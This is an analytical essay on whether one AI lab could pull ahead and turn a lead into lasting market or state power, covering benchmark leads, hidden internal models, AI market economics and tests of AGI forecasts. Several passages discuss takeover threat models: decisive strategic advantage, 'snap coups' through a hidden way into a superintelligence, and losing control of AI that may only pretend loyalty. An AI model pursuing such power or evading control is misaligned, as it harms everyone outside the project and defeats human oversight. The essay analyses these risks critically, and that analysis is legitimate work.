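Epoch counts models, and a lab's new model often overtakes its own previous one, so the lead passed between companies less often than every seven weeks. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 took over, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months without a break. Based on Epoch's scores and release dates, OpenAI also led from April 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

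That is a long time for one company to stay ahead, but it was not pulling away, because its lead was often tiny. When GPT-5.2 came out, it scored 153.8, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

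The newest scores are close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which is probably closer to the work of building AI. A lab could therefore have the best overall score without having the best AI for its own research.

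Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had joined Astra in first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place on a different measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Astra. In November, PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Carbon. Three companies have therefore been at or very near the top within a few months, which is hard to reconcile with a breakout among released models.

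Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The four-month figure is lower mainly because Epoch counts an open model as caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

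Estimates for particular skills are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on an estimate published in October 2026, and a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, found in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind in its internal tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but rates it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

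The lag has therefore grown slightly on the general index and shrunk in AISI's cybersecurity tests. Neither change looks like a leader pulling away, but the lag may be larger than these figures. According to Epoch, open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. And since open-weight developers usually have much less compute, their lag is weak evidence about the distance between the two or three richest labs.

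### Leads that released models don't show

All these rankings leave out models that labs use internally but haven't released, such as those whose test scores METR saw at Anthropic. Outsiders who see only released models can miss a growing lead.

Suppose the leader releases each model one month after starting to use it, and the follower releases its own immediately. If the follower is really five months behind, its public lag is four months. Now suppose the real lag grows to nine months, but the leader starts holding each model back for five months. The public lag is still four months, although the real lag has nearly doubled. If the leader held its models back for nine months, the two labs would seem level.

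Secrecy can also make a lead look larger than it is. If the follower holds its best models back for longer than the leader does, the real gap is smaller than the gap between their released models. Evidence that one lab has a strong unreleased model therefore does not show that it is pulling away, unless there is also evidence of what its rivals have.

Sometimes rivals release models so close together that a large hidden lead seems unlikely. AISI reports that two models it tested in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. If Anthropic had been far ahead in cyber capability, OpenAI would probably have needed much longer to produce a comparable jump. But either company may have had something better that AISI didn't test.

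A regulator could check for a hidden lead by asking every frontier lab when it began using each model internally, and having the same outside testers score the models, including on AI research tasks the labs haven't seen. The testers would have to repeat this every few months. If the leader's newest internal model was five months ahead of its closest rival's in one round and nine months ahead in the next, that would be evidence of a breakout, even if the two companies' products still looked equally good.

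## Checking whether a lead becomes lasting control

If tests like these showed one lab pulling away, that lab would have the best AI in the world, but not yet a monopoly, let alone power over governments. To make a lasting profit, it would have to charge much more for its AI than the AI costs to run, and keep doing so after rivals were selling something similar. To gain power beyond the market, it would have to use its lead to do something that rivals and states could not undo.

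### What turns a better model into profit

A lab can charge high prices if customers can't get the same thing elsewhere, but having the best model helps only with customers who need the best. A law firm might pay ten times as much for a model that misses fewer errors in contracts, while a shop that wants to sort its email will buy the cheapest model that can do it.

Switching costs, the time and money a customer needs to change suppliers, can help a lab keep customers even when its model is no better than the others. If a company would have to spend $5 million to rebuild its systems around another lab's AI, and wants to recover that within two years, its current supplier can charge up to $2.5 million a year more than the rival without losing the contract.

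Scale may also favour one large lab. An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes would add to the cost without delivering more water. AI looks similar, since a lab pays to train a model once and can then sell it to everyone. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and running it for all the world's customers costs $40 billion. One lab would spend $50 billion, while two labs that each trained their own model would spend $60 billion between them, or 20% more. But if demand grows until running the models costs $190 billion, the difference shrinks to 5%. The advantage of scale therefore lasts only if training costs keep growing along with demand.

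*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a theoretical market in which better AI attracts more users, whose feedback improves it further. In this market, if labs gain data fast enough relative to how quickly old data lose value, competition between equal labs becomes unstable and tips towards a single winner.

As a simplified example, suppose lab A has 110 units of useful data, lab B has 100, and a quarter of all data goes out of date each year. A's lead of 10 units then shrinks to 7.5, so the lead grows only if A's better model brings in over 2.5 more units of new data than B's. If it brings in one more, the lead is 8.5 and the labs are converging. If it brings in four more, the lead is 11.5, and A will attract even more users next year. But in Zhang and Zhang's model, even a market leader quickly loses value if it stops keeping up with the frontier,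 because customers care how good its AI is compared with everyone else's.

Finally, scarce computing power can keep labs' prices high, because labs without spare chips can't take on a rival's customers. But the profit may go to whoever sells the chips. If an hour on a chip is worth $10 to each of three equally good labs, they will bid against one another until it costs nearly $10. If one lab then pulls ahead, and the hour is still worth $10 to it but only $4 to the others, it can outbid them at a little over $4 and keep almost $6. A chip maker with no real competitors might still charge it more than that $4.

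### Why models may become a commodity

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that access to AI models is close to being a commodity, meaning a product whose buyers don't care who made it. They rely on an economic idea called the Bertrand paradox. If two companies sell the same thing, either can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so they undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of producing one more unit.

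Most industries avoid this kind of price competition, but Narayanan and Kapur think AI models meet the conditions for it unusually well. At least three companies have models that perform alike, and customers can see this from hundreds of benchmarks. The companies have similar costs, sell to the whole world and can change their prices at any time. Customers can switch easily with software that sends requests to any lab's model. The leading labs would also struggle to keep prices high by agreement, because companies with slightly weaker models would undercut them.

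Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed huge investment, including railways, electricity and aviation, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. In the late 1990s, telecom companies expanded their capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and the companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. Airlines typically keep only 2–4% of their revenue as profit. But their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecom companies earned so little. If he is right, unregulated AI companies might earn more.

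Thin margins would be a serious problem for investors, who may put $4–8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover $4 trillion in five years, the industry would need profits of $800 billion a year, which at a 5% margin requires $16 trillion in annual revenue. Recovering $8 trillion in the same period would require $32 trillion a year, about a quarter of today's world economy.

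Some people who expect RSI think it would destroy the profits that investors hope it will bring to AI labs. They expect AI that keeps improving its own software to eventually find methods close to the best possible. If the labs have the same chips and similar data, their software would then end up about equally good, however differently they started. None of them could charge much more than its running costs, and the profits would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as chips or private data.

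This argument depends on every major lab getting close to the limit. A lab that gets there a year early has a better product for that year and can spend the profits on chips. Like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, a lab could also stop selling its AI and use it to enter other industries. The richest labs also have many times more computing power than those behind them.

Narayanan and Kapur's prediction also applies mainly to a later period, after larger training runs have stopped producing much better models. People who expect an intelligence explosion think a lab could break away before then. Narayanan and Kapur call this "highly implausible", but they leave their reasons to a longer paper. Their essay is therefore better evidence about what happens if no lab breaks away than about whether one will.

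A price war can end in monopoly. If the two labs in the earlier example charge just enough to cover the $40 billion in running costs, neither recovers the $10 billion it spent on training. One may leave the market, and the remaining lab can then raise its prices. Low prices today are therefore weak evidence that the market will stay competitive. Open-weight models would limit what the remaining lab could charge, but only as long as someone was willing to pay to train them.

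### How labs could keep their customers anyway

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to escape low margins by selling products and services built on their models. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because customers find it hard to switch to a competitor.

An AI that has worked at a company for years has a record of past conversations, access to the company's documents, and tools adapted to how the company works. A rival's model may be just as capable but would start without these. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which may be the first product from a major lab designed to work like a colleague. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a company effectively could not fire a digital worker with years of such knowledge.

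Customers may also stay for reasons that have little to do with technology. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back. If clients can't tell good strategic advice from bad even in hindsight, they may choose an AI by its reputation, as they often choose lawyers.

Labs will not find this easy, because much of the data they need is in other companies' systems, such as those of Salesforce and SAP. Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that businesses already pay for. Large customers can insist on the right to take their data elsewhere. Most have also been reluctant to let labs train on it, which weakens the feedback loop that Zhang and Zhang describe.

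Even if labs succeed in locking in customers, one lab need not win everything, because three labs could each lock in their own. Switching costs would also make it less profitable for a lab to build a far better model, because it would have to win over customers who had spent years building their work around other suppliers.

### What prices and revenues can show

The natural-monopoly, commodity and lock-in arguments predict different things about the market:

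| If the market is becoming | Prices compared with running costs | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| A natural monopoly | Rise after weaker labs leave | Move to the largest lab |
| A commodity market | Fall towards running costs | Switch often, usually to whoever is cheapest |
| A market with strong lock-in | Stay high for products, even if access to models gets cheap | Stay, even when a rival has a better model |

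Prices have certainly fallen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks, at about a tenth of the price. But costs were falling too. Amodei guessed that AI efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is 5.7-fold over fifteen months. Lower costs could therefore explain most of the fall in price, so it doesn't show that competition was reducing profits. To test that, an analyst needs to check whether the margin on each model shrinks when a rival releases an equally good one.

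Revenues fit the lock-in argument better than the others, though not perfectly. Narayanan and Kapur report that OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, a finished product. In early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue by selling access to its models, although sales of its programming product, Claude Code, were growing very fast. Anthropic has had its first profitable quarter, which is surprising if model access is already a commodity. A shortage of computing power could explain this. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to keep the labs' margins high, while Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass. If margins on model access stay high once chips are plentiful, that will count strongly against the commodity argument.

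A large share of sales doesn't by itself show that a lab has lasting control. Suppose one lab has 60% of a $100 billion market and a profit margin of 2%, while another has 20% of the market and a margin of 40%. The first earns $1.2 billion and the second earns $8 billion. The larger lab may be keeping its prices low to gain customers it can't keep.

Early leaders often lose their advantage. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, points to Yahoo, which lost its early lead on the internet, and to BlackBerry and Nokia, which lost theirs in smartphones. Smith also asked current and former OpenAI staff about the company's high costs and the risk that its product would become a commodity. They said none of this mattered, because OpenAI would be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

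### From the best AI to power over states

That reply makes sense only if the first lab to build AGI gains a kind of power that competitors can't erode. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this expectation the "dominance doctrine" and set out its reasoning:

1. AI takes over AI research, and even a small lead grows into a breakout.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop and mass-produce new weapons and defences, which give it a decisive strategic advantage.
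3. The leader stops all other AI projects, by threat or by force, and no challenger can arise.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which has to be enough for "complete world domination". A company with 90% of all AI sales would fall far short of this, and so would a state with the strongest army if its enemies could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons.

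*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might destroy a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", nuclear retaliation would also fail, perhaps because AI could find all the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or because missile defences had become good enough to stop its missiles.

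Hendrycks and colleagues think fully automated AI research could lead to lasting control. They imagine an AI as good as a world-class researcher that works 100 times as fast. Ten thousand copies would do as much work as a million such researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a project with these copies would get through a decade of AI development in a year. It might then build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and use it to speed up every kind of military research. They describe this route to warn against it, because they expect any state that attempts it to provoke its rivals or lose control of its AI.

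As explained earlier, the same lead in time means a larger gap when growth is faster. If growth also keeps speeding up, the gap itself keeps widening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which two economies follow the same path, but one started earlier. If each grows as e^(t²), where t is time, and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader's economy is

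e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

times as large as the follower's. Under ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio never changes:

| Time | Leader's size relative to the follower's, exponential growth | Faster-than-exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |

If the unit of time is a year, the leader has a year to use this advantage, but if it is a week, the leader may not be able to do much before the follower reaches the same size.

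Amodei's essay applies similar reasoning to countries. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips, but thought China might not if the United States enforced its export controls. In that case, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei saw "at least the possibility" that they could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help make smarter AI.

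People who cite this passage to show that one lab will win everything overlook the word "possibility" and the reference to several American companies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* describes the essay as a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one, although it also quotes Amodei's more cautious wording. Anthropic was bolder in a pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues cite from TechCrunch. It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, but it again referred to more than one company.

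Amodei also thought China could take a commanding lead even if its AI was only as good as that of the US, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and has a huge industrial base. If so, a country with the best AI may still lose to one with many more factories. He also thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". That prediction has not come true so far, since Chinese developers were still making such models in 2026, a few months behind the leaders.

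### What could stop the leader

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for lasting control. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. AI at level 30 might easily defeat a country with AI at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it would defeat one with AI at level 29. A leader may need to be many levels ahead, and its rivals can copy its methods or steal its models in the meantime.

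Turning better designs into weapons also takes time. A new power station or high-tech factory takes about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers automated factories that could build copies of themselves in two years. If three quarters of them did so and the rest made other goods, their number would double about every two and a half years. At that rate, a six-month head start gives the leader only 15% more factories than a rival that began with the same number. The essay argues that growth could eventually become far faster, since fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. A six-month lead would be decisive if robots ever multiplied that fast, but AI would first have to solve many problems outside the data centre. The leader might not need many factories if its weapon was software, for example in a cyberattack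 that disabled a rival's defences.

A lab could lose its lead to theft before it has built anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which protects a lab against the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. They say people generally put AI companies at level two or three. But a thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, so theft helps a rich state much more than a small company.

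Rival states could also attack the leading project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do so rather than let one country gain a strategic monopoly. Rivals might secretly disrupt training, hack the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

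Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure that this would work for long. Sabotage can't stop better algorithms from spreading, which could eventually let a country train powerful AI without huge data centres. Cyberattacks have rarely done serious, targeted damage even in wartime, and a leading lab could use its AI to find and fix its own weaknesses. That might leave missiles as the only credible threat, and using them would risk nuclear war. Still, an attack that only delayed the leader could be enough to let rivals catch up, for example if the leader was six months ahead and lost its main data centre for six months.

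The lab's own government may act sooner than any foreign one. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss proposals for an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the government using emergency powers to direct chips to a single site. If that project won, the state would have the power, and shareholders in the previously leading company might get very little. But Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the government. An engineer with a hidden way into the system might be able to do this.

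The winner could also lose control of its own AI. A company or state has a decisive strategic advantage only if its AI still does what the company or state wants. The speed of an intelligence explosion gives a project its lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it also makes losing control more likely, because people have less time to test each system before it builds the next.

This lowers the chance of a human winner, but it may not cancel out the effect of the larger lead. Suppose that without an explosion, a lab has a 10% chance of getting far enough ahead and a 95% chance of then keeping control of its AI, so the chance of both is 9.5%. If an explosion raises the chance of a sufficient lead to 60% and lowers the chance of keeping control to 60%, the chance of both is 36%. The explosion would make a human winner less likely only if the chance of keeping control fell below about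 16%. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept a figure that low, since they think people who start a full-speed recursion will very probably lose control. But a rival would gain nothing if the leader lost control, because the leader's AI could then dominate everyone, including the leader.

### How long control would have to last

Suppose one project overcomes all these obstacles and dominates the rest of the world. For its control to last, several things would have to stay true, year after year:

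1. Rivals don't catch up, even if the leader's progress slows or reaches a limit.
2. Nobody steals the leader's models, copies its weapons or finds a defence against them.
3. The leader keeps getting enough chips, energy and raw materials, including from suppliers it doesn't control.
4. No government or alliance breaks up the project, seizes it or destroys its equipment.
5. Each new generation of its AI still obeys it.
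6. The people in charge stay united, and their successors also want to keep control.

Small risks add up over time. If each of these six conditions has a 98% chance of holding in any given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that all six hold is 89% over one year but only 30% over ten. For control to be permanent, the yearly risk has to keep falling. If the total risk starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the leader has about an 81% chance of keeping control indefinitely.

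Most arguments for dominance don't include a reason why the risk would fall like this. Faster growth widens the gap only while it lasts, and a new weapon gives an advantage only until somebody copies it or learns to resist it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a first mover's advantage might last for years or even indefinitely, but those two claims need very different evidence. A large technical lead could produce a few years of superiority, but to keep control indefinitely, the leader would have to use those years to prevent any later challenge.

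A leading lab could turn its lead into lasting control by stopping every other AI project, as the dominance doctrine assumes. It could also take control of resources that rivals would need later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests rare minerals, the best sites for power stations and, eventually, materials in space. The essay compares this with Russia, which increased its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful largely because of that land. But the tsarist regime that conquered the land lost power in 1917, which shows that an advantage can outlast the people who won it.

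AI might help rulers avoid being overthrown as the tsars were. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can turn against them, and on successors who may have other plans. A regime with an automated army and civil service would need far fewer human supporters. It could also save a copy of an AI that had proved loyal and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies to prevent that loyalty from changing. Better surveillance would help it find opponents early. These methods could reduce the yearly risk of losing power, but they work only if the regime can tell real loyalty from pretence, and nobody yet knows how to do that for AI much smarter than people.

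These methods also require control of armed force. A company whose only advantage is a much better product can't use them, and its customers can reconsider whenever a contract comes up for renewal.

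## Telling a forecast from an article of faith

When OpenAI staff said the company's high costs didn't matter because it would be the first to build AGI, they may have been making a forecast or professing a faith. Critics of the AI industry often call such beliefs religious, by which they may mean that the story resembles salvation or apocalypse, that the belief benefits the people who hold it, or that no evidence would change their minds. Only the last of these bears directly on whether people hold the belief as a forecast.

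### Gods, prophets and conspiracies

The belief clearly resembles a religious one. In both, a being far wiser than people will arrive soon and either save or destroy them, and a small group that understood this early has to prepare for it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, compares the theories that grew up around Yudkowsky to medieval theology, brilliant and intricate but cut off from how people actually built AI (*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, Noema, December 2025). He grants that these theories clarified some questions about control and long-term risk.

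In *The Reverent in the Right*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) writes of an "AI god" that shares Silicon Valley's values, such as gathering resources and constant optimization. He credits this point to the programmer Maciej Cegłowski and the writer Ted Chiang, who both made it before large language models existed. Some people in the industry have encouraged the comparison to religion. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* describes how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office.

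*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, compares the belief to a conspiracy theory instead. Heaven considers a machine that is smarter than people and can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" rather than a technology.

A flood warning resembles the story of Noah, but people can still check it with a river gauge. The resemblance is a reason to ask for good evidence, because people repeat stories about the end of the world whether or not they are true, but we can't tell from it what the evidence will be. Heaven's phrase "unmoored from reality" is a claim about evidence, and it was easier to defend in October 2025 than a year later. By then AI was doing most of the coding at several frontier labs, though nobody has built a machine that can do everything.

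### Who gains from the belief

O'Sullivan's main charge is that the prophecy gives power to the people who make it. If a company is building humanity's last invention, investors may stop asking when it will make a profit. If the invention could also kill everyone, the company's leaders can present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and each lab can point to a less careful rival as a reason to hurry. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that firms posing as the only credible experts on safety can escape antitrust and privacy law. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar charge against people outside the labs, arguing that those who warn most loudly about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along.

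If someone benefits when people believe a claim, that is a good reason to discount their word, but it doesn't make the claim false. A drug company profits when people believe in its drug, and the drug may still work. O'Sullivan thinks who benefits from making people believe AGI is coming matters more than whether it is, and he doesn't claim to settle the second question.

O'Sullivan also offers some evidence about how sincere the believers are. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back. O'Sullivan concludes that it was about profit and never about saving humanity. But some employees may have thought Altman was the best person to build AGI safely, in which case both their belief and their financial interest would have led them to support him.

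A belief is more revealing when its holder stands to lose something by it. Daniel Kokotajlo broke with OpenAI in 2024 before he helped write *AI 2027*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a more recent case in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He writes that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, now wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A pause would probably cost OpenAI a great deal of money.

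Critics could reply that such warnings also make the industry look important. But if they treat both racing ahead and calling for a halt as proof that the belief serves the industry, then nothing believers do could count against that explanation, and the critics would be holding it on faith, as they accuse believers of doing.

### Forecasts that people set out to fulfil

Recht advises reading many AI forecasts as design documents. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that a rogue AI would need to escape: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and amplifying its own intelligence. Cegłowski thought the believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be using this list as a checklist of what to build. Recht points out that Anthropic's pitch already included automating coding in 2021, so he sees its success as the result of a plan rather than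 a sign of special foresight. O'Sullivan describes a similar effect on a larger scale, in which the prophecy draws money and researchers away from other kinds of AI, so the future comes to match it even if it was inaccurate at first.

If the planners have money and skill, though, their plan is useful evidence about what will happen. Recht admits that none of the critics he recommends would have expected AI coding to work so well.

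A lab can plan only its own work. Anthropic could decide to automate coding, but it couldn't control whether OpenAI and Google did the same. The belief that one lab will break away also brings money to several labs at once, so it may help make automation happen while making it harder for any one lab to pull far ahead.

### Dates and definitions that move

O'Sullivan comes closest to saying the belief is immune to evidence when he discusses dates. Since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI in a couple of decades, and the date has kept slipping. He argues that such a date is near enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to put off accountability.

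A forecast of AGI is also harder to prove wrong if the forecaster can choose between definitions afterwards. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Tech Policy Press reports that a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft instead measured it by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. A company might earn that much from a programming tool that can do little else, or it might meet the charter's definition and lose money.

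Still, a series of missed dates from different people doesn't show that any of them ignored the evidence. One researcher may have been wrong in 1970 about 1990, and another in 2005 about 2025, but both may have had good reasons at the time. To show that someone's belief is immune to evidence, a critic has to follow the same person or group for years and see how they respond when a predicted date passes or something unexpected happens.

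### "Directionally correct"

The blogger Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends part of the belief, although he leans towards scepticism. He divides it into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building AI, which will greatly speed up progress. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every mental task. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

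Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and the scale. Recursive self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, superintelligence may be weaker and more uneven, and the world may change more gradually. Even then, the believers would be right about where AI is heading. Williams also knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the believers could be right about the speed and the scale too. He thinks governments and others should take that possibility seriously when they make decisions.

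Williams accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the believers have a better recent record than many of their critics, at least on what AI can do. His examples include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 after working with Claude. Williams reports that others have since independently verified the proof.

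This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the whole subject as a cult. It gives much less support to the claim that one lab will win everything, which is not among his three. Bostrom argues that whether one project breaks away depends on how fast the takeoff is, so a believer who is right about automation but misjudges its speed could be completely wrong about who wins.

### Five tests

These tests can show whether somebody holds a belief as a forecast:

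1. Did they give a probability and a date? "AI could soon improve itself" can never turn out wrong. "There is a 60% chance by the end of 2027" can at least lose marks.
2. Did they name an observation that would count against it? They have to do this in advance, and outsiders must be able to make the observation.
3. Have they revised it in both directions? Evidence about something as uncertain as AI should sometimes point to later dates and sometimes to earlier ones. If a forecaster can tell which way the next revision will go, they should already have made it.
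4. Has somebody scored their earlier forecasts, including those they would like to forget?
5. Do they have separate evidence for each of the five links, or do they stretch evidence about automation to cover the rest?

The tests show whether someone who holds a claim has a way of finding out if it is true. Passing or failing all of them doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

### Anthropic's claim of 2023

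In the spring of 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise up to $5 billion over two years. TechCrunch obtained its pitch deck, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) quotes it. Anthropic wrote that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that it believed "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

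This is the breakout claim in a form meant for investors, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in their believing it. It did give a rough date. But it gave no probability, and it did not define "best", "too far ahead" or "anyone". The score therefore depends on how one reads the sentence:

| Reading | What would refute it | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company leaves all the others behind | Several companies stay level at the top | Wrong so far |
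| The few companies with the best 2025/26 models stay ahead of everybody else | Another company takes the lead in 2027 or later | Too early to score |
| New companies can't catch up, but established rivals may | A newcomer takes the lead in 2027 or later | Too early to score |

People who cite the deck as evidence for a single winner must rely on the reading in the first row, although Anthropic wrote the plural "companies". That reading has fit events poorly. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI and was three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. Google had been at or near the top a few weeks earlier.

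The reading in the second row has held up better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still make the best models, and the developers of open-weight models are still some months behind. But the gap hasn't grown as large as one would expect if nobody could catch up. The deck's "subsequent cycles" have hardly begun, so the first real evidence will come in 2027. But the sentence gives no end date, so if an outsider took the lead in 2031, Anthropic could say that it had meant only the next two or three generations of models.

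Anthropic could easily have made a claim that can be scored, such as an 80% chance that the company with the highest ECI score at the end of 2028 will have been among the top three at the end of 2026. An investor could then have asked why Anthropic chose 80% rather than 50%, and what it would expect to see in 2027 if the forecast was wrong.

The deck also offers one argument for several links. If a model automates large parts of the economy, its maker may earn a lot of money and buy more chips. But several companies can do this at the same time, and in the quoted passage Anthropic gave no reason why their rivals couldn't copy them.

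### The record of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has given outsiders much more to check. Its members' median dates for an intelligence explosion (the dates by which they each thought one as likely as not to have begun) were later than 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post that accompanied the scenario in 2025, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that things would move at least that quickly. The scenario was therefore not the team's central forecast, although the title the team chose suggests it was.

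Since then, the dates have moved both earlier and later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company with it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo changed his forecast partly because METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, seemed to be doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

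Another reason was a change in Kokotajlo's judgement. He had thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings of task length, so at four months per doubling, the lower bar alone brings the date forward by about six months. Such a revision can be reasonable, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a measured trend.

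By August the team was openly unhappy with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method that starts from how much AI speeds up a lab's programmers and tracks how quickly the gain doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. After two doublings the gain is 2, and programmers are three times as fast. The forecast dates became slightly earlier, but the new method depends on the speed-up, which is hard to measure.

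The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, the chance of this had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They said the model had been wrong and that they had no firm conclusion about why.

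All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless labs or governments deliberately slow progress. At that point, a company would rather have its research done by AI alone than by a team of the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

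#### How well the scenario has done

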